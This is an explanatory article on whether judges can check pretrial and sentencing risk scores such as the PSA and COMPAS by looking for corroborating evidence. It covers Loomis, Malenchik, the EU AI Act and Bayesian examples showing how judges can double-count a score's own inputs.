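# Can judges check algorithmic risk predictions by looking for corroborating evidence?

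## What are judges asked to do when a score must be corroborated?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. No court has yet found the person guilty, so the decision depends largely on a guess about the future. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) lists two risks that judges ordinarily weigh at these hearings: that the person will miss a court date, and that they will commit a new crime before the case ends. Judges make similar guesses at sentencing, as do parole boards when they consider releasing someone from prison.

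Many courts now give judges a risk score to help them decide. The score is a number or category for how likely a person is to do something such as reoffend or miss court. It comes from a risk assessment instrument, a questionnaire, formula or model that turns facts about the person into the score. By 2019, close to two-thirds of US jurisdictions used one before trial, according to a survey cited by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2023), an organisation that helps courts adopt one of these instruments. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most instruments in use are based on older statistical methods. They could identify only one working system built on more advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

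Courts and legislatures have often hesitated to let a score determine whether someone goes to jail. A common compromise is a corroboration rule, which legally requires other evidence to support a score before a decision may rest on it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court set such a condition in *State v. Loomis*, and the EU's AI Act contains a related one. Whether the rule works as a check depends on what other evidence the judge has and on whether other evidence can support a prediction at all.

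### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its scoring system is public. Suppose police have arrested Daniel Hale, an invented 21-year-old defendant, for stealing a car. He has an open shoplifting charge from earlier in the year and one misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last spring. He has no felony convictions, no record of violence, and no past jail sentences.

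A pretrial officer looks up these facts before Hale's first hearing and doesn't need to interview him. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) describes how staff in that Illinois county start from the charge that the arresting officer recommended. They try to recalculate if the prosecutor files a different one, though occasionally the prosecutor files too late for that. Software adds up points for nine factors, five of which add nothing in Hale's case. The other four add points as follows, under the tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020).

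| Fact about Hale | Points: missing court | Points: new arrest | Points: new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| **Total** | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result on the report** | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | no violence flag |

Without the open shoplifting charge, which nobody has proved, Hale's seven points for a new arrest would drop to four, and his score would drop from 5 to 3. If he were two years older, he would score 4.

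The PSA's points are based on about 750,000 past cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, which its developers searched for facts that tended to go with missed court dates and new arrests. According to *The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021), a fact had to raise the likelihood of a missed date or a new arrest by at least 5 percent to qualify, and for the violence flag it had to double the probability. So Hale's 5 reflects how people with records like his have behaved and includes no information about why he missed court last spring.

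Each jurisdiction then writes its own chart for turning scores into suggested conditions, such as release with supervision. The same score can lead to different suggestions in different counties, and the judge may ignore them.

### What reaches the judge

The PSA's terms of use (Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, 2022) require the report to show a person's results on all nine factors along with the three separate results, so a judge can see what went into them. The organisation's page *About the Public Safety Assessment* lists other information judges typically have: the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, and the person's family ties, work, housing and health. Judges may also hear from lawyers and victims.

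Sometimes judges have far less information. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a trial in four Utah counties where judges made the first decision from files alone. A file held the charges and a sworn statement of a paragraph or two, almost always from the arresting officer. The judge could also search online for the person's criminal history, and in cases the researchers picked at random, the file included the PSA printout. Neither Hale nor his lawyer would get to speak in such a system. The charges and criminal history overlap heavily with what the PSA has already counted, so the main new information is the officer's statement. Judges also have little time for each case. DeMichele and colleagues, who interviewed judges in three jurisdictions, note that a judge may make dozens of these decisions in one court session.

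### How well the scores predict

PSA scores do separate higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, compared the scores with what happened in 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts.

| PSA score | Missed court (by court score) | New arrest or charge (by new-arrest score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
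| 2 | 16.8% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 20.3% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 28.1% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 34.0% |
| 6 | 51.5% | 40.4% |

About a third of people with Hale's score of 5 for a new arrest were arrested again, and even among people with the highest score, most were not.

Researchers usually summarize this kind of sorting with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to reoffend had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip would give 0.5 and perfect sorting would give 1. In New Mexico the AUC was 0.713 for missing court, 0.678 for a new arrest and 0.584 for the violence flag.

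Those figures are typical. Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial instruments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the range in that review as 0.64 to 0.73. For instruments that courts use at sentencing, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. For instruments that police use, Burghart, in *Risk assessment at the policing stage*, summarises a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found 0.67. Researchers' descriptions of these results differ more than the figures do. Desmarais and colleagues call their results typically "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues call theirs poor to moderate and decline to use the standard labels for AUC values because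 researchers apply them inconsistently. Fazel and colleagues also found that studies by an instrument's own developers tended to report higher figures.

An AUC, however, measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. As Fazel and colleagues point out, a "high risk" group might reoffend at a rate of 30% or 70%, and the AUC alone would not show which. Only two of the 36 studies in their review reported calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. In one of those two, an instrument for sexual reoffending predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were. The PSA gives no percentages on its scales, so a judge looking at Hale's printout has to decide what a 5 means. In the Kentucky data quoted in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), 20% of people with that score had new criminal activity, compared with 34% in New Mexico. Some of the gap may exist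 because the New Mexico sample contained only felony cases.

Rare outcomes are even harder. The base rate is the share of people in a group who do the predicted thing. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the base rate for violent rearrest before trial at 2 to 5% in most jurisdictions. In New Mexico, 12.7% of people with the violence flag had a new violent arrest, compared with 4.7% of people without it. The flag therefore carries some information, but about seven in eight people who had it had no new violent arrest on record.

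There are two further reasons for caution about all these numbers. First, researchers can see outcomes only for people whom judges released, which is called the selective labels problem. Greiner and colleagues explain how it can make a good instrument look bad. If judges keep the riskiest people in jail, the high scorers left in the data are the less risky ones. Second, "new arrest" is a broad category. Under the PSA it includes a citation or a summons, and many studies, according to *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), count serious felonies and petty misdemeanors together.

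### Corroboration in ordinary evidence law

Lawyers have long asked for supporting evidence when they distrust a single source. Article 192 of the Italian code of criminal procedure is unusually explicit about this. Its first paragraph lets judges weigh the evidence as they see fit but requires them to give reasons. Mennea (2020), in a commentary on *Codice di procedura penale, art. 192*, stresses that the reasons must identify both the results and the criteria the judge used.

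Under the next paragraph, a judge can infer a fact from other facts, known as circumstantial evidence, only if that evidence is serious, precise and consistent. Roughly, each piece must make the conclusion much more likely, it must not fit an innocent explanation equally well, and all the pieces must support the same conclusion.

Under Article 192, a judge may use an accomplice's statement only together with other evidence that confirms its reliability. Suppose a second man, arrested with Hale, claims that Hale drove the stolen car. He has an obvious motive to shift the blame. Camera footage of Hale at the wheel would corroborate his statement, but the account of a friend who heard the story from him would not, because it has the same origin as his claim.

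The Italian judge Giovanni Canzio, in *La motivazione della condanna penale*, reads article 192 as one of several rules that require a judge to show how a piece of evidence proves a fact and to state the basis for the inference, such as a generalisation from experience. Once the judge has written down this reasoning, a defence lawyer can challenge it.

### Supporting something that has not happened

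All of this assumes that the event has already happened. If Hale drove the car, the drive left traces that a judge can look for. But when a score predicts that he will miss a court date next month, no traces exist yet. The judge can only find further reasons to expect him to miss it, such as that he has no fixed address or has told someone he is leaving the state. In effect, the judge is adding a second forecast to the first, and usually nobody has measured how accurate the second one is.

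It is also less clear what would confirm a risk score than what would confirm the accomplice's claim, which is either true or false. An estimate that Hale has a one-in-three chance of a new arrest is compatible with Hale being arrested or not, so neither outcome could show that the estimate was right.

Part of the job carries over from ordinary evidence law. The entries behind the score are claims about the past, so the judge can check whether Hale missed that court date and whether the open charge is his or another man's. Correcting a wrong entry would change the score.

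The remaining question is whether Hale differs from the other people who score 5, and the judge may have information about this that the instrument lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish extra material that is informative, such as expressions of remorse, from noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue. But a judge may not be able to tell which is which at the time.

The problem of the accomplice's friend also arises here. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research describes the PSA's inputs as the same information judges normally consider. A judge who writes that Hale's open charge and missed court date support his score of 5 has used two of the score's inputs to confirm it. Evidence is independent of a risk score if it neither went into the score nor exists because of it. Hale's address would qualify, since the PSA does not use it.

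Even a well-supported score predicts only what will happen if the court releases the person without intervening, and the judge has to decide more than that. Imai and colleagues object that this leaves out whether an intervention would help, since some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail and others would offend either way. If Hale missed his court date because he forgot it, a reminder might help more than bail. If the judge keeps him in jail, nobody will find out whether he would have come to court.

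### What a real check would need

Three well-known tendencies can also distort a judge's reasoning about corroboration. Anchoring is the tendency to keep a later estimate close to a number seen first, even when that number deserves little weight. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and credit evidence that fits a conclusion already held. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search for evidence. DeMichele and colleagues cite experiments from the 2000s in which trial judges relied on mental shortcuts, including anchoring.

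DeMichele and colleagues recommend that judges use risk scores to question their own hunches, whereas a corroboration rule has judges question the score. Judges can do both, but when the hunch and the score agree, neither practice gives them much reason to look further.

For the rule to work as a check on a score like Hale's, four things have to hold:

1. **The judge has independent evidence.** There must be something in the file or the hearing beyond the record that produced the score.
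2. **The judge can tell a good score from a bad one.** This means spotting wrong entries, and recognising defendants whom the score fits poorly, more reliably than by chance.
3. **The score does not steer the judge during the search.** If a 5 on the first page changes how the judge reads the officer's statement, the statement is no longer separate support for the 5.
4. **The judge acts on the result.** Where the evidence fails to support the score, the judge must be willing to override it, which means making a decision that departs from what the score or its attached recommendation suggests. If the judge would have sent Hale to jail whatever the file contained, looking through it protected him from nothing.

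## What do laws and courts require?

Wisconsin's corroboration rule comes from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any involvement and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three under the plea agreement, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

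The report prepared for the sentencing hearing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial instrument whose maker, Northpointe, keeps the formula secret. COMPAS gives people separate scores from one to ten for their risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general, and reoffending violently. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The report warned against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence.

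Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment tools all suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The two sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

### Why the score could not decide the case

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the formula's secrecy kept him from checking information the judge had used against him, that using a score about groups denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly considered his sex. His expert witness testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

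The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments, but the one about groups shaped its rule. The justices reasoned that COMPAS can identify a group of people who reoffend often, but not a particular person who will. As an example, they quoted the state corrections department's guidance that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing on supervision will score medium or high for violence, even if they have never committed a violent offence. If such a score decided a sentence, the defendant could object that the judge had not sentenced him as an individual.

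Judges may use the score to divert low-risk people from prison, to set the terms of probation, and as one factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. The score may not be the deciding factor in that supervision decision, and it may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. These rules are hard to reconcile. Finding that someone cannot safely stay in the community usually means sending them to prison, so a judge who gives the score some weight in the supervision decision has also given it some weight in the prison decision.

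The judge must also explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". And any presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry a written warning, which in 2016 had to make five points:

- Northpointe's claim to a trade secret has kept the weighting of the factors hidden.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
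- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections staff, to help with treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

All five cautions are reasons to distrust the score, but none would help a judge decide how much to discount a particular defendant's score of 8. Researchers have since tested experimentally whether cautions like these change decisions.

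### How Loomis's own sentence passed

At a hearing after the sentencing, Horne explained that he had used COMPAS to corroborate findings he had already made, and that without it "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court accepted this, concluding that he had given the score "little or no weight" and had properly considered the crime, Loomis's criminal record and his history on supervision. Horne had not seen the full set of cautions, which the Supreme Court first required in this decision, but the justices thought this made no difference because he had relied so little on the score.

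This reverses the Italian rule on accomplices, under which a court cannot rely on an accomplice's statement unless other evidence supports it. In Loomis's case, the judge had already reached a conclusion and used the suspect evidence, the risk score, to confirm it.

The other factors also overlapped heavily with the score. The COMPAS report listed Loomis's answers to 21 questions, including how often he had returned to custody while on parole (five times or more), how many times he had had a new charge or arrest on probation (four), and how many times police had arrested him in all (twelve). His "history" and "history on supervision" therefore made up much of what COMPAS had counted. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who wrote a separate opinion agreeing with the result, cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues in which four facts predicted arrests just as well as COMPAS did: sex, age,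 age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests. If that holds generally, a COMPAS score and a criminal record may each add little to the other.

The court used "independently" in a different sense, to mean that the other factors would justify the sentence without the score. Factors can pass that test even if all of them went into the score. To check whether the score is right about Loomis, a judge would need information that COMPAS did not have. The seriousness of the crime is a reason to punish him whatever he might do next, so it can support the sentence without supporting the prediction.

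In fairness to the justices, Loomis never argued that the other factors were too weak, and his lawyer conceded that Loomis would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. According to Abrahamson, the justices refused to accept a brief from Northpointe on how COMPAS works, then repeatedly asked both sides about it at oral argument and got few answers.

A future defendant would have a hard time proving that a judge broke the rule. In Wisconsin, failing to explain the reasons for a sentence is an error that a higher court can correct. But a defendant who claims the judge relied on something improper has to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and it is hard to see what that evidence could be if the judge says the score made no difference. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, a distinction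 that depends on what the judge was thinking.

### Indiana allows the overlap openly

The Indiana Supreme Court had reached a similar result six years earlier in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). The defendant was a 20-year-old who had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. He received a six-year sentence, with two years suspended. Probation staff had given him a high score of 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers areas including criminal history, work, family, companions and attitudes. He had also taken a screening test for substance dependence.

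The trial judge mentioned both test results twice. The transcript of the second mention has so little punctuation that the justices could not tell whether the judge meant that the risk of reoffending was high "according to the LSIR", or that the risk was high and the test results were only a guide to treatment. They upheld the sentence without resolving this, because the judge had given many other reasons. Malenchik had a long record, had committed the crime while on probation, and had faced two earlier attempts to revoke his probation. The judge also considered him dishonest and unwilling to change.

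Under the Indiana rule, a score may supplement other evidence but is not a reason for a harsher or milder sentence. On the day it decided *Malenchik*, the court also decided *J.S. v. State* (2010), which the Indiana Office of Court Services summarises in Case Clips. The defendant wanted his fairly low LSI-R score to count in his favour, and the court referred him to its holding in *Malenchik*. In *Malenchik*, however, the court also said that a defendant could use a good result to argue for a suspended sentence.

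The Indiana Supreme Court saw no reason to exclude a risk score just because it may reflect facts that "are separately shown by other evidence", since judges at sentencing often hear the same information more than once. That is a sensible reason to let judges consider the score, but repeating information does not confirm it. If Malenchik's arrests raised his LSI-R score and the judge then listed them as separate support, the judge was using the same evidence twice.

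Part of the decision does leave room for a real check. Some LSI-R items require a probation officer to make a personal judgement, such as whether there is "some room for improvement" in an area of someone's life. The justices noted that a judge who has heard the evidence may rate those items differently. A defendant can also bring contrary evidence or challenge how the officer carried out the assessment. But when Malenchik objected that defence lawyers do not get the scoring sheets before the hearing, the court answered only that they would see the results in the presentence report. A defendant who sees only the total score will find it difficult to dispute the officer's rating of their attitude.

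Judges in some states may have to consider risk scores. The Indiana justices wrote that trial judges should consider such scores "if possible", and the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that Kentucky law required sentencing judges to consider them.

### The EU's ban and its exception

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans selling or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing someone's personal data to evaluate them. Recital 42, part of the Act's preamble, explains that under the presumption of innocence, people should be judged on what they have actually done. It lists nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car among the traits that are not enough to judge someone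 on without a reasonable suspicion.

The exception works like a corroboration rule. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment is "already based" on facts that are objective, can be verified and have a direct link to a crime. As written, this is stricter than *Loomis*. Someone has to be able to verify the facts, and "already" means the human assessment must have had its basis before the system was used. A judge who reads a score and then looks through the file for support would not obviously qualify.

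The wording suits a police investigation best. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, give the example of two men whom police suspect of planning an armed robbery. Officers have already found them discussing gun purchases in dark-web chat groups, and an AI system then helps by combining data on their vehicles with data on places. The chats and the system's output both bear on whether these two men are planning this robbery.

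A bail hearing is different, but the Commission puts it under the same exception. In its example of a permitted use, a judge deciding whether to detain someone accused of a serious crime uses an AI tool trained on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. The Commission does not specify which facts about the accused the judge must already have, or whether those facts must make a new crime more likely.

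The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, come closer to an answer. In one example, a tool predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and the "verifiable facts" are that a court has convicted the person or that the authorities are holding them on suspicion of a crime. In another, police score young suspects in custody, and the exception applies because the scoring comes after the detention.

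On that reading, Daniel Hale's arrest for stealing a car would be enough, assuming that a points table like the PSA counts as an AI system, because the arrest is a verifiable fact directly linked to a crime. But everyone at a bail hearing has been arrested, so the arrest cannot help a judge tell whether Hale's score of 5 is too high. Article 5(1)(d) covers only predictions of criminal offences, so the ban would not apply to his score for missing court unless missing court was itself a crime.

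The word "solely" offers a second way around the ban, because a prediction that also draws on other elements is not based solely on profiling. The European Commission tries to stop people from exploiting this by requiring those elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful". This is the closest any of these rules comes to a standard for how good the support must be. As written, though, the elements may be part of the risk assessment itself, so a model that includes a criminal record might meet the requirement with no further evidence from the judge. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines define what makes a fact objective and verifiable.

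The ban has applied since February 2025, and national regulators have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes. These fines apply to whoever supplies or uses the system. National criminal procedure determines whether a person detained by a judge is released.

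### Human oversight, from December 2027

Tools that predict reoffending and are not covered by the ban count as "high-risk" systems, which must meet more duties. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier cannot avoid this category simply by adding a human reviewer.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppliers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission adds that these people need the training and authority to assess the output properly and to step in when necessary.

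The only cognitive bias the Act mentions is automation bias. A judge who guards against it by reading the whole file instead of accepting the score could still be influenced by anchoring or confirmation bias while reading.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that the Act puts the main burden on suppliers, although automation bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A supplier can put a warning in its manual, for example, but it cannot give a judge with dozens of hearings that day more time for each one. Laux and Ruschemeier also see difficulties in enforcing a duty about what people are aware of.

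None of this applies yet. The oversight duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. According to the European Commission's timeline, the rules for high-risk systems of this kind now start on 2 December 2027.

A recent Dutch case shows a kind of error that oversight in individual cases could easily miss. The probation service was using an instrument called OxRec about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that an investigation found its estimates of reoffending risk were wrong in a quarter of cases and relied on outdated data, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. A probation officer can check whether a client's record is correct, but can't tell from the client's file that the model behind the score is out of date.

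### Reviewing a match instead of supporting a decision

The EU Court of Justice took a different approach in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passenger records. EU law lets authorities run automated checks on these records to find people who may have links to terrorism or serious crime. According to the European Commission's summary of the judgment, no authority may take a decision with adverse legal effects based only on an automated match. Staff must review every match individually by non-automated means, using objective criteria to decide whether that passenger might really be involved. The review must also catch false positives and prevent discriminatory results.

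Under *Loomis*, a judge can discuss other factors without examining the score. Here, the reviewer must examine the machine's output and be prepared to reject it. The Commission suggests that this case law may help interpret "human assessment" in the AI Act. If so, a judge who receives a high score would have to ask whether the defendant is a false positive.

That would be a better question than the one in *Loomis*, though much harder to answer for a bail decision. An airport reviewer may discover that two passengers share a name, or that a suspicious route has an ordinary explanation. But a false positive in a forecast is someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and nobody can know who that is on the day of the hearing.

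### Virginia and Italy

Two laws from 2025 require less. Virginia's statute on AI tools in criminal justice covers decisions including pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. The judge or other responsible official must make the decision, and a defendant may challenge the use of a tool's prediction in any way the law already permits. The statute does not require other evidence, so a judge who read the score, thought about it and followed it would have complied.

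Italy's Law 132/2025 likewise lets only the judge decide what the law means, how to weigh facts and evidence, and how to rule. But it may have more effect than Virginia's statute, because article 192 already requires Italian judges to give reasons. A judge who wrote only that the score was high would have trouble meeting that duty.

No rule in this group clearly requires evidence that the score has not already counted.

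| Rule | What counts as support | Must it be new to the score? | Who checks | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Factors that justify the sentence without the score | No | The judge, then appeal courts | Possible resentencing |
| *Malenchik* | Other sentencing evidence | No, overlap is acceptable | The judge, then appeal courts | Possible appeal |
| AI Act, article 5(1)(d) | Verifiable facts linked to a crime | No, but the facts must come first | Regulators | Ban applies, with fines |
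| *Ligue des droits humains* | A reviewer's findings on objective criteria | Not stated, but the review cannot be automated | Staff, for each match | No adverse decision |
| Virginia | Nothing specific | No | The official who decides | Ordinary legal challenge |
| Italy | Nothing beyond ordinary evidence law | No | The judge, then appeal courts | Ordinary appeal |

### What the rules achieve, and how wording can satisfy them

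There is still a good case for these rules. They keep a named person responsible for the decision, and in most courts that person must give reasons that others can read. Abrahamson made this argument in *Loomis*. A written explanation gives appeal courts something to review, lets the defendant and the public follow the decision, and encourages judges to keep up with research on the tools they use. Without the scores, decisions might not be made carefully either. The Wisconsin Supreme Court observed that decisions about treatment and supervision had often depended on a judge's intuition or the usual practice of corrections staff.

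The EU's ban also applies outside the courtroom, where its requirement of verifiable facts makes it much harder to score people whom nobody suspects of anything. The European Commission gives the example of a police force that scores children for future violence, partly on the risk levels of their siblings and friends, and then registers and monitors those with high scores. This system is probably illegal because there is no crime for the facts to be linked to.

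A corroboration requirement is a much weaker safeguard for people who are already in court. Almost anyone who gets a high score has a criminal record, and a judge can cite that record as support without looking any further. The law professor Christopher Slobogin made a related criticism soon after *Loomis*, in a ProPublica article that Urban Milwaukee republished as *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*. He argued that a defendant with a high score will be much less likely to get the minimum sentence or stay out of prison, other things being equal, even though the opinion says the score should not be decisive.

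An appeal court would struggle to tell whether a risk score had changed a sentence. Two judges could each sincerely write that they would have imposed the same sentence without the score, with one right and the other wrong. Their written decisions could be identical, even though the score may have sent the second judge's defendant to prison. A defence lawyer can challenge a false fact, such as a missed court date that never happened, but has no ground for challenging a true fact that the judge has counted twice, because the rules allow it.

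Abrahamson proposed that judges set out on the record the instrument's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the particular defendant. That requirement would have been harder to satisfy with a list of prior convictions, because Horne would have had to discuss the COMPAS score itself. No other justice joined her opinion.

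## When does other evidence add anything to a prediction?

Under *Loomis* or *Malenchik*, a judge can cite the defendant's past convictions to support a high score. Whether this makes the prediction more likely to be right depends partly on arithmetic.

Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, and police will arrest 150 of them again before trial if it releases them all. The base rate is then 15%. An instrument gives a high score to 90 of those 150 people (60%) and to 170 of the other 850 (20%). A high score is therefore three times as common among people who will be arrested again as among those who will not, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3.

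Bayes' rule uses the ratio to update a probability:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the number of people who will be arrested again divided by the number who will not. Before anyone sees a score, the odds are 150 to 850, or about 0.18. Multiplying by 3 gives 0.53, and dividing 0.53 by 1.53 converts the odds to a probability of about 35%. Counting people gives the same answer, since 90 of the 260 high scorers will be arrested again. This is close to the 34% that researchers found in New Mexico for people with Daniel Hale's score of 5.

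The result depends on the base rate as well as the score. If only 5% of defendants were going to be arrested again, the same high score would mean a risk of about 14%. *Rates of violence in patients classified as high risk* found a similar pattern with real instruments. The share of "high risk" people who became violent varied widely, even for the same instrument, and was higher in populations where violence was more common. It concludes that without local base rates, the evidence does not support attaching a fixed probability to a score.

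### Counting the same convictions twice

Suppose the judge opens a high scorer's file and finds past convictions. Among all 1,000 defendants, 80% of those who will be arrested again have past convictions, compared with 40% of the rest, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds of 0.53 by 2 gives 1.06, or a probability of about 51%, so the judge now thinks a new arrest is more likely than not.

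That would be correct if the score were unrelated to convictions. But the instrument counted past convictions, so most people with high scores have them. Perhaps 88% of the high scorers who will be arrested again have past convictions, as do 80% of those who will not. The ratio among high scorers is therefore only 1.1, and a past conviction raises the risk to about 37%.

| Group | Will be arrested again | Will not | Risk |
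|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 150 | 850 | 15% |
| High score | 90 | 170 | 35% |
| High score and convictions, if the two were unrelated | 72 | 68 | 51% |
| High score and convictions, when the score counted them | 79 | 136 | 37% |

Multiplying the separate ratios is safe only when the two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. This means that among people who will be arrested again, those with high scores are no more likely than the others to have convictions, and that the same is true among people who will not be arrested again. The condition fails here because 40% of all the people who will not be arrested again have convictions, compared with 80% of those in this group who have high scores.

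The judge needs to know whether people with convictions do worse than other people *with the same score*. They might do slightly worse if, for example, the instrument records only whether someone has a conviction. It would then treat one conviction the same as six, but the judge can see the difference. If the instrument already gives the convictions their full weight, citing them again adds nothing.

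The error grows as the judge cites more of the score's inputs. If an open charge, a missed court date and a past conviction each had a ratio of 2 and the judge counted all three again, the estimate would go from 35% to 81% even though the judge had learned nothing new. Judges don't multiply odds at the bench, but they make the same mistake when they list the inputs as separate reasons.

Evidence from outside the formula can overlap with it too. People with no fixed address may miss court more often because letters don't reach them, and the PSA counts missed court dates. If so, the score already reflects some of what the judge could learn from Hale's address. The overlap is harder to see when the prediction helped produce the evidence, as when police watch someone more closely because of a score.

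### Why a search for support nearly always succeeds

A judge could avoid all of the score's inputs and look only for new warning signs. There are many, such as unemployment, drug use, debts, a recent move, weak family ties, or a rude remark to the arresting officer.

Suppose there are ten such signs, each present in 20% of the people who will not be arrested again, and that having one sign makes the others no more or less likely. Each of these people has a 0.8 chance of lacking any particular sign, so the chance of lacking all ten is 0.8^10, or about 0.11. About 89% of the people who will not be arrested again therefore show at least one warning sign.

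In the earlier example, 170 people had high scores but would not have been arrested again. If the signs are unrelated to the score, a judge who requires one supporting fact will find one for about 152 of them, so the rule would protect the other 18.

Each sign in this example can still be informative. Suppose each appears in 40% of people who will be arrested again and 20% of the others. About 99% of the first group have at least one sign, compared with 89% of the second. Finding at least one sign therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, even though each sign has a ratio of 2 by itself. This finding raises the estimated risk from 35% to about 37%.

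A judge who checked all ten signs and found only one should be reassured. People who will be arrested again have four of the ten on average, and the others have two. Someone with exactly one has a risk of about 7%, because the nine missing signs lower the estimate. If the judge counted only the sign that was present, with a ratio of 2, the estimate would be 51%.

Warning signs tend to occur together. For example, someone who has lost their job is more likely to have debts. The calculation therefore overstates the share of people with at least one sign. If all ten signs always appeared in the same people, that share would be 20% instead of 89%. The share in real files is probably somewhere in between, although a judge who has not decided beforehand what would count can choose from more than ten facts.

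There is some evidence that the reasons judges list can differ from their actual reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of bail decisions in which judges said they considered many factors, including criminal record, work and local ties, but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

A judge looking for evidence against the score would instead seek facts that are more common among people who stay out of trouble. Such facts have likelihood ratios below 1, and one with a ratio of one-third would bring the 35% back down to 15%. The judge might learn that Hale has started a job since his last arrest, or that his brother will drive him to court, although someone would have to measure how much either fact changes the risk.

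Searching for evidence against a high-risk prediction has the same weakness if the judge stops at the first such fact, since most people who will be arrested again also have something in their favour. The search is useful mainly because it makes the judge look at facts they would miss if they looked only for support. In a fair check, the judge would decide in advance which facts to look at, then count both those that support the prediction and those that go against it.

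### The broken leg

Some facts are strong enough to overturn a good statistical prediction. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared predictions by formula with predictions by clinicians. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put his chance of going near zero.

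The broken leg matters so much because the table didn't account for it and hardly anybody goes to the cinema with a freshly broken leg. Its likelihood ratio is close to zero, which outweighs odds of 9 to 1. Similarly, if Hale had crashed the stolen car and was going to be in a hospital bed for the next three months, his score of 5 for a new arrest would be nearly useless. A judge looking only for facts that support the 5 could easily miss the hospital stay.

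Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice broken legs that formulas leave out, but he thought someone should check how often the clinicians were right. We can collect all the cases that a clinician said were different and compare the clinician's accuracy in those cases with the table's. Meehl advised ignoring the clinician if the clinician still did worse.

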